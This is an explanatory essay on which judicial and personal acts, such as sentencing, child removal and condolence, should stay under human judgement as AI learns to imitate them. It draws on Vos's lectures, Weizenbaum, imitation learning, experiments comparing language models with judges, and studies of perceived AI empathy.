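# Which human behaviours should stay under human judgement when AI can imitate them

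## What is being asked, and who has asked it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now produce much of what people produce when they judge, advise or console one another, from a reasoned court judgment to a letter of condolence. For most of computing's history, people kept such acts to themselves because no machine could perform them. As that reason disappears, judges, philosophers and computer scientists have had to ask which acts people should keep anyway. The question covers official decisions about a person, such as a prison sentence or a ruling on a benefit claim, and unofficial acts between people, such as comforting a friend or apologising.

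Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), put the question to lawyers in his Blackstone Lecture at Pembroke College, Oxford, on 27 November 2024. He was not sceptical about AI and took it for granted that courts would use it.

### Vos's spectrum

Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, arranged the tasks that machines can take over, or soon will, along a spectrum. At one end lie broadly mechanical decisions, such as the amount of a pension or the damages due to someone with a personal injury. He thought people would probably grow relaxed about machines making these, because the algorithms would be fairly transparent and an appeal to a human judge would add to confidence. Legal advice and more complex judgments sit in the middle. At the far end he put cases he called "peculiarly human", with four examples:

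- whether to remove a child from its parents
- whether to switch off a life support machine
- whether to treat a murder less seriously because provocation caused severe emotional distress
- what sentence to pass when the defence offers emotional mitigation, a plea for leniency that rests on the offender's emotional circumstances

He said most people would probably find it inconceivable that society would let a machine decide such cases, or perhaps even assist with them. His reason was that these cases depend on human empathy, which machines lack and which nobody can easily train them to replicate, "at the moment at least".

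Of those two claims, only the one about replication can change with better engineering. Vos expected it to change. Later in the same lecture he predicted that AI would fairly soon handle complex tasks, including ones that involve empathy, at least as reliably as people do. His case therefore rests mainly on his view that some decisions ought to stay with people "despite the AI's undoubted capability".

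He named three factors that should determine where on the spectrum AI may acceptably advise or decide: people's confidence in the technology, the higher cost of using humans, and ethics or fundamental rights. Confidence and ethics can be reasons for or against using a machine, but in the lecture cost is mostly a pressure that may settle the matter before anyone has debated it.

Vos also saw that his spectrum would not clearly separate the decisions that need a human from those that don't. He tentatively proposed a fundamental right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence. This is one version of a right to a human decision, meaning a moral or legal claim to have a person, and not only a machine, decide one's case. He noted that an injured pedestrian may be upset when a machine calculates a lower award than expected, so even arithmetic can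 provoke emotion. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a decision can upset someone without requiring empathy to make. But he was also unsure whether empathy is the only thing people want to protect, which is a harder doubt to answer.

### How his view moved

Six months later, in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* at Durham University, Vos (2025) described his earlier claim about what people would never accept as "perhaps too unequivocal". Others had persuaded him that some people, though certainly not all, may prefer a machine for the cases at the far end of his spectrum, because it takes the emotion out of a decision about the custody of a child or the end of a life. A father who fears that the judge will sympathise with the mother, for example, has a reason to prefer a machine. Vos also recalled a school debate in which the prevailing view was that the public would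 never tolerate speed cameras.

Vos gave up a prediction about public acceptance, but he still held that machines cannot actually show mercy or sympathy, and that people value those qualities in whoever judges them. He also stated the underlying question more clearly than he had in Oxford, saying that society must decide which tasks it wants people to keep doing, including those that machines can do equally well and faster.

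By 2026 his emphasis had shifted again. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (2026), a February speech at the Old Bailey, Vos assumed that individuals and businesses would actively want machines to decide at least their minor disputes. He said people should remain central to final decisions affecting someone's life, unless that person had accepted another method in advance. In April, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), he told Scottish judges that economics made it inevitable that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions. He also said younger people do not share their elders' hostility to the idea, but offered no survey as evidence. In Sydney in August, in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), he said the rule of law requires resisting autonomous judicial decisions by machines unless the parties have given fully informed consent.

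Vos now relies on consent for much of the argument that he based on empathy in 2024. Consent suits two companies with a construction dispute but fits Vos's own four examples badly. A young child cannot give informed consent to a machine's ruling on where it will live, and a patient on life support often cannot consent to anything. Vos's Old Bailey speech listed among the open questions which judicial decisions humans should always make, and when, if ever, a person should be able to consent to a machine's decision. He left office on 31 October 2026, the date the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary had given in *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary* (2026).

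### Weizenbaum's "ought not"

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached the same question almost fifty years before Vos, through ELIZA, a chatbot he published in 1966. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how it worked. The program scanned a typed sentence from left to right, looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords, and used rules attached to a keyword to turn the sentence into a reply. "Everybody" was a higher-ranked keyword than "I", because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, and the program could reply by asking whom. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist in an interview can pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

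The program produced its replies by very simple means, and Weizenbaum said so in print, but people still confided in it. Joshua Pauling recounts in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* that some of Weizenbaum's colleagues asked for privacy while they used it. Psychiatrists began to suggest such programs for real patients, which troubled Weizenbaum more. He wondered how therapists must see their patients if they think their own work is processing information by rules.

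Weizenbaum gave his answer in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), and *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the central passage at length. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that they can also flip coins in very sophisticated ways, but he wrote, "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks." Some of their answers might be right, but the grounds for them would "always and necessarily" be ones that nobody ought to accept. For Weizenbaum, the limits on what computers should do were therefore ethical, and no technical or mathematical result could define them.

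Weizenbaum makes two objections in this passage. The first concerns the basis of the decision, and the words "always and necessarily" mean that no improvement in the machine would answer it. This is a principle-based objection, since it remains however well the machine does the task. The second is that nobody ought *now* to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise. This is a performance-based objection, since it would no longer apply if a computer became wise and did the task well. Readers who cite Weizenbaum for the first objection sometimes rely on the second.

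Accounts of the book often present it as a contrast between deciding and choosing. In Pauling's paraphrase, a computer calculates its way to a decision, while a person exercises judgement to make a moral choice. The book's subtitle is *From Judgment to Calculation*. In a passage that Berry also quotes, Weizenbaum refused the word "judgment" for a computer's output because a logical process "could have only one outcome". This argument is less convincing now. Vos told his Durham audience about experiments in which machines gave equally compelling reasons for deciding a case either way. Any difference between deciding and choosing must therefore lie in something other than the number of possible outcomes. Weizenbaum suggested one possibility when he wrote that people come to know some things only because other people have treated them as human beings.

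He extended his "ought not" beyond courts and clinics to any project that would substitute a computer for a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". That includes most comforting, which is no longer a remote example. Pauling cites a 2025 survey by the American organisation Common Sense Media, which found that more than half of teenagers in the United States regularly use AI companions. Of those who do, 31% find talking to them at least as satisfying as talking to people.

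### Can it, would it do it well, and should it?

Disputes about machine judges tend to confuse three questions: whether a machine can perform the act, whether it would perform it well, and whether it should perform it. As a result, people can seem to disagree when they are answering different questions, as two recent examples from Britain show. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, holds that AI should never displace the fundamentally human role of judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, reports that Richard Susskind, who writes on the future of the legal profession, argues that lawyers are wrong to expect the need for human judgement to protect them from AI. Sumption is speaking of what ought to happen and Susskind of what will, so they could both be right.

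If a machine does a task badly or cannot do it at all, that is usually enough to show that it should not do it, but doing the task well is not enough to show that it should. Suppose a family court tested a system for ten years and found that, on every available measure, its decisions about removing children from their families turned out better for the children than those of experienced judges. A mother who loses her child to that system can accept all of the evidence and still ask whether anyone considered her account of events, or who will answer to her for the result. Greater accuracy would not address either question. One could reply that nobody owes her those things, or that the child's safety matters more, but either reply would be a claim about what people owe each other, which further test results could not establish.

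The answer may still be yes. The stronger the evidence that a machine performs well, the more harm we can expect someone to suffer if it is refused. Vos's usual example is an injured claimant who waits two years for a judge to award a sum that a machine could have set at once, perhaps at the same amount. Few people would insist on that wait just to have a human sign the award.

"Well" is also less clear than it sounds. Vos pointed out in Durham that judicial decisions do not always have a single right answer. In sentencing, for example, judges have discretion to choose among several permissible outcomes. In *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (2026), he recalled the irritable judges of the past, whose erratic rulings probably drew no more appeals than those of their steadier colleagues. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people's acceptance of a decision does not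 always depend on its quality.

The gap between what AI can do well and what it should do is even wider for apologies. A man who has wronged his sister could have a machine write and send her a more graceful and perceptive apology than he could manage. She could fairly reply that she was waiting to hear from him. An apology's value depends partly on who makes it, so better wording can't make up for his absence.

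### Five ways to share an act

Whether a machine should do something also depends on what the person still does. A person and a machine can divide the work in at least five ways, set out here for a court case and a letter of condolence.

| Arrangement | What the person does | In a court case | In a letter of condolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine informs | Decides, using material the machine has gathered | The machine summarises the papers | The machine reminds the sender of the funeral |
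| The machine recommends | Decides, with a proposed answer in view | The machine proposes a sentence and the judge passes one | The machine suggests what to say and the sender writes it |
| The machine decides subject to approval | Accepts or rejects the output before it takes effect | The machine drafts the ruling and a person signs or refuses | The machine writes the letter and the sender reads and posts it |
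| The machine decides subject to appeal | Steps in only if someone objects | The machine fixes the damages and a judge hears any challenge | The machine sends the letter and the sender writes only if the recipient asks |
| The machine decides alone | Nothing in that case | The machine closes the dispute | The machine writes whenever a death notice appears |

Human oversight means any arrangement in which a person can check, change, stop or reverse what the machine does, so every row but the last allows for it. A human in the loop is the narrower case in which a person must approve each output before it takes effect. A machine decision is one that an automated system makes about a person without human judgement on that case. A machine that decides alone makes such decisions, and so does one that decides subject to appeal, until somebody appeals.

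Several of these arrangements already exist. In Sydney, Vos described an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association announced in December 2025 for small construction disputes argued on documents alone. It evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator then reviews the reasoning. He also cited eBay, which says it settles 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. Letting a machine set damages, with an appeal to a judge, is still only his proposal.

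English courts have stopped well short of that. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of October 2026, commits judges to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". This wording excludes a machine that decides alone, but leaves open whether "support" covers only summarising the papers or also proposing the result. Vos told his Sydney audience that he found the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the most difficult.

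Private uses of AI are also harder to check. A court can publish rules about how its judges use AI, and litigants can hold it to them, but a widow who receives a signed letter of condolence can't tell whether her friend wrote it or only approved it.

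## What does a machine copy when it copies human behaviour?

A machine can write a letter of condolence that passes for a friend's because its developers trained it on a vast amount of human writing. Machines learn to draft judgments and advice in the same way. Engineers call this general method imitation learning, and its details determine what the machine copies from people. They also limit replicability, meaning how far a machine can produce the same observable behaviour as a person in the same situations.

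### From recorded cases to new ones

Behavioural cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. A developer starts with a record of situations and what a person did in each. For a judge who sets damages, the situation might be a file giving the injury, the claimant's age and the lost earnings, and the action would be the award. The developer then has a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, predict the action in each situation. A training program measures the gap between the predictions and the judge's awards, changes the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. When the gap stops shrinking, the developer gives the model files that no judge has decided and treats its predictions as decisions.

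*LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper that applies the method to scheduling jobs, gives the usual formula for the mismatch:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the record, $s$ is a situation in it, and $a$ is the action the person took. The model's adjustable numbers are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the model's probability for that action in that situation. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the record. A pair of situation and action counts as about 0.1 in the average if the model gave the person's action a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gave 10%. Training lowers this average, which raises the probability of whatever the person did.

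The formula does not measure whether the person was right. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explicitly assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations show the correct action.

Language models apply the same formula to text. The situation is all the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), so one long written judgment supplies thousands of pairs. After this general training, developers often fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour they want. *Aviary* (2024), which trains language models on scientific tasks, describes this fine-tuning as behaviour cloning and notes that the examples can come from people or from a stronger model.

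Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of for resemblance to an example. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) describes a system that starts with cloning and then adds reinforcement learning. Today's chatbots are therefore only partly imitators, and when one departs from human practice, the rewards may be the cause.

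### A 96.1% agreement rate

Suppose a tribunal has a model trained to copy human decisions and tests it on 1,000 past cases left out of the training data. The model agrees with the human decision in 931 of the 950 ordinary cases (98%), but in only 30 of the 50 unusual ones (60%). Its overall agreement rate is 96.1%.

The system departs from the human decision in 20 of the 50 unusual cases, which account for more than half of its 39 disagreements, but an official who hears only the overall figure could reasonably think it ready for use. A rival system that agreed with the human in 96% of both kinds of case would depart from the human in only two unusual cases. Its overall score would be slightly lower, at 96.0%, so anyone who chose on that figure would buy the first system. Training has the same weakness, because the formula also averages over the record, and a kind of case that makes up a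 twentieth of the record gets a twentieth of the weight.

Some of the 20 disagreements may be cases that the human got wrong. The 60% figure can also be calculated only because somebody sorted the cases into ordinary and unusual beforehand, which testers rarely do in practice. (Whether such a system treats the person with the unusual case fairly is a separate question.) The problem also arises with real courts. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four leading language models forecast every case argued on its merits in the United States Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but conventional measures overstated their performance.

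A model can also do worse in use than in testing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems such as robots, warns that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the system meets once it is acting. The risk is greater when one action leads to the next, as in a conversation, because a small mistake can produce a situation slightly unlike those in the demonstrations, where a larger mistake is more likely. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) proposes an imitator that abstains when conditions have shifted too far from its demonstrations. A tribunal could use one to send unfamiliar cases to a person, but only if the case files show what makes those cases unfamiliar.

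### What the record leaves out

Often they don't. Imagine a housing officer who interviews a tenant behind on her rent and gives her six more weeks to pay. The file shows the arrears, the dates and the extension. It may leave out:

- facts that the officer saw and nobody wrote down, such as the tenant's difficulty in reading the form
- the officer's reasons, for which the file has only a stock phrase about hardship
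- the options she considered and rejected, such as starting court proceedings
- what she would have done in cases that never arose, for instance if the tenant had read every letter and ignored them all

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses mathematically what happens when an expert acts on something the learner can't observe. A model can partly compensate by using other recorded details that tend to accompany the hidden fact. If tenants who struggle to read mostly apply by telephone, the model will learn to give telephone applicants more time, and its predictions about old cases will improve. But its predictions will fail when the council moves everyone to telephone applications. The paper distinguishes between predicting what the expert did and knowing how her action would change if one fact about the situation changed, a difference that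 a high score on past cases tends to hide.

The council could narrow the gap by filming its interviews and asking officers to explain their decisions at length. But an officer's explanation is itself behaviour, and there is good evidence from judges that such explanations can omit what influenced the decision.

A model that copies human decisions also copies their bias. If officers gave tenants with foreign names less time, a model reduces its mismatch with the officers' decisions by doing the same. Deleting the names may not help, because an address can carry much of the same information. The philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg have a more ambitious remedy, which DeVita describes and then argues against in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* To allocate donated kidneys, they would survey people about which features should count, such as medical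 compatibility and time on the waiting list, and correct the training data for features that should not, such as race. The machine would then copy the judgements people endorse rather than the ones they make. Some features, including a history of alcohol abuse, are controversial, so somebody would still have to decide which judgements to correct. DeVita's own objection is that people acquire moral knowledge by living among other people, which no quantity of survey answers can replace.

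A copy can also improve on the original. Suppose the housing officer usually gives tenants in the same position six weeks, but sometimes four or eight, depending on how tired she is. Her tiredness isn't in the file, so the model can't predict it. The model gives six weeks the highest probability, so an operator who always takes the most probable answer gets six weeks every time. If six weeks is right, the copy decides better than she does. But this removes only her inconsistency. If she regularly gives foreign tenants two weeks less, the most probable answer for them is also two weeks less, and the copy will give it every time.

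*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a gain of this kind in sentencing. It compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper treats this as a sign of greater accuracy, using the average as a cautious stand-in for the correct sentence, which nobody knows. The experiment is good evidence of consistency but weak evidence of anything more, because a machine that always gave the average would score perfectly without considering the facts of the case, and if judges as a group are too lenient in rape cases, the average is too.

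A machine can also outperform people because it was trained on outcomes rather than on their decisions. In a study of bail in New York, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) fitted a model to defendants' behaviour after release rather than to judges' decisions. They estimated that using it could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. We can learn little about imitation from this result, though people often cite it in arguments about machine judges.

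### How close are the copies?

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this three-party test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Questioners took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular persona, so they were right only 27% of the time. They took it for the human 36% of the time without the persona, and took ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time. The result shows that a machine can pass for some person or other, although five minutes of chat between strangers is an easy setting for an imitator.

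Passing for a particular person is harder. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions in each person's place. The simulations matched people's real answers about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time, so the simulations were roughly 85% as accurate as the people were. The simulations did less well at predicting choices in economic games. Part of their success probably comes from the interviews, which supply some of the reasons and history that an ordinary file leaves out. Answering a questionnaire is still very different from making a personal decision, such as whether to forgive a brother.

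A machine can agree with a person without having copied that person. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, ran a large set of his contract law exams through ChatGPT after he had graded them. The law school's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* quotes him as finding a "very high correlation" with his own grades. He had given the model little guidance, so it must have matched him by applying standards that law professors share. This suggests that less of his grading was personal to him than he might have thought.

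Experts sometimes prefer the machine's work to that of their peers. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind that contract law students ask. They then made 2,918 comparisons between answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the models' answers 75.33% of the time and flagged 3.53% of them as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the human answers.

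### Judges and their machine counterparts

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports the closest comparison between a language model and professional judges. Posner and Saran reused materials that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 United States federal judges and 91 law students. In the case, a general appealed his conviction by an international tribunal for aiding war crimes. The legal issue was whether the prosecution had to show that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

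Spamann and Klöhn gave half the participants a precedent under which the conviction should be upheld, and the other half one under which it should be overturned. They also varied whether the general was remorseful and had gone on to work for reconciliation, or was unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal. This difference had no bearing on the legal issue. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

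The groups differed most when the precedent favoured conviction and the general was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges did. With the same precedent but an unsympathetic general, every judge upheld the conviction, as did GPT-4o in 24 of 25 runs. Across the whole experiment, GPT-4o's decisions depended on the precedent but not on the general's character, and the students behaved in roughly the same way. The exact percentages are unreliable because only 31 judges were spread over four conditions, though the effect of sympathy on the judges was statistically significant.

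None of the judges mentioned sympathy when they explained their decisions. Posner and Saran think this omission may explain GPT-4o's behaviour. Language models learn from judicial opinions and textbooks, which contain what Posner calls the "official story" of judging, in which the law determines the result. If judges leave their sympathy out of what they write, a model trained on that writing can't learn to copy it. On this view, GPT-4o imitated how judges explain their decisions, and followed those explanations more closely than the judges did.

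The experiment doesn't establish this theory, attractive as it is. GPT-4o could not process the full trial record, so Posner and Saran gave it summaries, which may have removed the subtler signs of the general's character. Of four newer models that processed the full record, two showed a sympathy effect like the judges' in at least one setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reverse in one setting, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect. The rewards and restrictions that developers add after the imitation stage could also make a model stick to the rules.

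Prompting didn't close the gap. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges feel sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, it acknowledged the general's good works and then dismissed them. The only prompt that made a difference asked the model to assess the ruling as a legal scholar. They report that it then agreed more often with the conviction of the *sympathetic* general, while the judges leaned the opposite way.

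They also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, because otherwise law students, who decided much as it did, would also be better judges than the professionals. This argument is hasty, because students could be better at ignoring one irrelevant fact in one case and worse at nearly everything else judges do.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), a follow-up, used a better model and a more ordinary dispute, taken from an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In the dispute, a woman suffers $750,000 worth of pain and other non-financial harm in a car accident while her friend is driving. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge's choice of law decides how much she gets. A judge in Wyoming must follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A judge in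 South Dakota follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived. They varied the judge's state, the place of the accident and which friend was more sympathetic, for eight versions in all.

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy did not explain the judges' departures from the law. They applied the damages cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, which suggests that many of them thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages.

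The 52% figure overstates how often the judges broke the law. Across the four versions set in each state, the judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77% of the time on average and South Dakota's standard about 45%. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always points to the parties' home state. If it doesn't, some of the judges' "errors" there were uses of discretion. The judges also had only 50 minutes.

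The other models' scores varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% and GPT-4o 90%, while two older models scored only 50%, slightly below the judges. GPT-4o and both Llama 4 models avoided the cap much as the judges did, possibly because their training text contains the same sense that caps are unfair. If so, they had learned a human tendency that the two most capable models in the test did not show. All these models are now at least a generation old, but in this experiment the more capable models followed the rules more strictly and so resembled the judges less.

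Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found the same rigidity on a larger scale. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models instead applied whichever one they were told to, largely ignoring justice when told to follow the law and disregarding the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. Asking the models to consider a litigant's sympathetic qualities, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

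### Is the same output the same act?

AI "sounds like a judge" (Paar, 2026), and it also summarises evidence and states the law like one. Even if engineers removed every difference that these experiments found, so that the machine's rulings matched a good judge's word for word, some philosophers would still deny that the machine had judged anything.

Turing would have thought the denial pointless. He proposed his test to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. He conceded that a machine might do something very different from what a person does, but he saw no need to worry about that if the machine could play the imitation game well. He also pointed out that behaviour is our only evidence that other people think, and that we politely assume they do.

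In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a given length, and at each turn the machine finds one that begins like the present conversation and prints the next line. It could talk as well as its programmers, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. If he was right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, and most philosophers accept that conclusion. Today's language models can't work like Block's machine, because there are far too many possible conversations to store.

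Block was writing about intelligence, and the claim that a different process makes a different *act* goes further. Everyday cases partly support this claim. Two landlords send the same woman the same letter of refusal, one because her income is too low and the other because of her religion. Many countries' laws treat only the religious refusal as discrimination. But the landlords would also respond differently to a wealthy applicant of the same religion. Different reasons usually lead to different behaviour in some case, and the difference would show up in a long enough test. Much of the worry about a machine's reasons is therefore a performance-based objection, which better copying would answer. A principle-based objection requires that reasons matter even when two deciders would act alike in every possible case.

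Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) argues that the reasons behind an act matter when the act is judging. Afrouzi imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would have written, using only statistical patterns in earlier texts. Suppose it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why. The true answer is that certain patterns of characters made this order the likely next text, which explains the wording but gives Tom no reason to pay. A human judge who said she ruled against him because she had missed lunch would also give him no reason to pay. Afrouzi requires a judge's rationale to be an attempt to justify the result, even if the attempt fails. He holds that any AI working by correlation will fall short of this, however accurate it becomes.

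He limits the claim to acts where the rationale matters. He says nobody would lose anything if the monster replaced an economist who forecasts markets, because the economist also works from correlations. He says the same of a newspaper critic's book review, which is more debatable.

The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2019 that an AI judge need not explain how it reached a result as long as it gives persuasive reasons for it. Afrouzi answers that those reasons were never the basis of the decision, and that courts owe part of their authority to deciding on the basis of reasons. He thinks this matters most when the law could justify several outcomes. The court's choice is then right partly because a defensible process produced it, and he doesn't think choosing by correlation is such a process.

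His argument depends on the premise that a system that works by correlation can't also be acting on reasons. He can stipulate this for the monster, but someone has to show that it's true of real machines. A physicist could in principle describe everything in a judge's brain as moving particles, and the judge would still have had her reasons. One way to test what someone's reasons were is to change the facts and see whether the decision changes. GPT-4o's rulings changed when the precedent changed but not when the general's character did. If a human judge ruled this way, we would take it as evidence that she based her decision on the precedent. It isn't proof, because a model could respond to the wording of a precedent without understanding why precedents should count.

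People also do poorly on this test. The judges in that experiment cited the law, but a fact about the defendant that none of them mentioned influenced many of their decisions. Three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they had chosen, though haste may explain this, since they had only an hour. As DeVita notes, people often rationalise a decision after making it, and finding one's actual reasons is harder than it sounds. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner complains that machines' stated reasons may not be what drives their decisions, but his own experiments suggest that this is no less true of judges.

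Afrouzi accepts that a human judge's stated rationale may, as far as an observer can tell, be no more genuine than a machine's. But he replies that we are certain the machine's isn't genuine and can only suspect the same of the judge's. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment provides some evidence for the suspicion, while the certainty about machines rests on the disputed premise. Judges and machines may still differ in a smaller way. A judge swayed by sympathy has failed at something she was trying to do, and a colleague who noticed could tell her so and expect her to mind. If Afrouzi is right about machines, a machine that cites a precedent isn't trying to do any such thing. Tom would owe the ten shillings either way, so he has grounds for complaint only if he was entitled to someone's judgement as well as the right result.

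## Does it matter that the machine does not feel what it expresses?

Vos's 2024 argument rested on empathy, which he thought machines lack. A chatbot will still tell a widow that it is sorry for her loss, in words many of her friends would be glad to have written. Whether she misses anything when the chatbot feels no sorrow depends partly on what empathy is.

### Three kinds of empathy

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three kinds. Cognitive empathy is recognising what another person feels, emotional (or affective) empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is caring enough to want to help. Suppose a man tells a colleague that his wife has left him. The colleague shows cognitive empathy if she notices that he is more ashamed than sad, emotional empathy if she feels some of his shame herself, and motivational empathy if she wants to make his week easier. A person can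 have one kind without the others. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) points out that psychopaths can be very good at reading emotions while feeling none of the remorse that goes with emotional empathy.

Cognitive empathy shows most clearly in behaviour, because the colleague can say what she thinks the man feels and he can tell her whether she is right. Emotional empathy is something the colleague feels herself, and he sees only signs of it, such as her tone of voice, which an actor could produce. Motivational empathy is harder to classify, because anyone can offer help in a sentence, but few people would cover his shifts for a month without caring about him at all. A machine that only exchanges text can match nearly everything a person could put in a message, but it can't cover his shifts.

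Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, expect AI to equal or surpass people at recognising emotions, but hold that current AI neither shares feelings nor cares. One of them, the psychologist Anat Perry of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, said at a conference reported by Nautilus magazine that chatbots can express motivational empathy, by signalling that they want to relieve someone's pain, but that a chatbot claiming to share the pain is "just faking it". Her remark is compatible with the paper's claim that AI doesn't care, since a machine can signal a wish it doesn't have.

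### When readers don't know the author

Readers who don't know who wrote a reply generally find a machine's more empathic than a person's. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies that compared chatbots with clinicians on questions from real patients. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy, and the two exceptions both concerned dermatology. The results of 13 of the 15 studies could be pooled in a meta-analysis, which put ChatGPT's average rating 0.87 standard deviations above the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). Howcroft and colleagues equate this to about two points on a ten-point scale. If a reader compared one randomly chosen reply from ChatGPT with one from a clinician, ChatGPT's would seem more empathic about 73% of the time.

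None of the people giving these ratings had asked the question themselves. They were clinicians, students, laypeople or patients standing in for the one who had. They also rated only written text, in which a doctor can't nod or wait for someone to finish crying. Clinicians answered their own patients with the records in front of them in only two of the studies. Several others took the doctors' answers from Reddit, where doctors reply to strangers unpaid and have good reason to be brief. Length probably explains part of the gap. In one study of questions to plastic surgery teams, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than the humans', but its short replies did not score significantly higher. The results also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic. The pooled studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so current models might do better.

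In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, compares a language model's consolation to the result of a contest at a livestock fair in 1906. Hundreds of people guessed a cow's weight, and the average was better than most of the guesses. A language model has learned from an enormous number of attempts at consolation, and combining them removes the clumsiness of each. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," Thornton says. If he is right, the words that reach the widow draw on other people's understanding of grief, although none of those people had her in mind.

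### When the label changes and the words don't

Most of those studies hid the author. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead varied who people believed the author was, across nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the basic version, a participant described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while another participant, or an AI, supposedly wrote a reply. An AI wrote the reply in both cases. People rated replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. Participants who suspected, without any prompting, that their human partner had used AI gave lower ratings.

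In one study, researchers had an AI write replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or concern, and labelled them as written by a human or by an AI. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where one of the researchers works, reports that people rated replies that emphasised understanding almost the same under either label. Replies that emphasised shared feeling or concern seemed more empathic when people thought a human had written them. People apparently accept that a machine can understand them, but discount its claims to feel or care.

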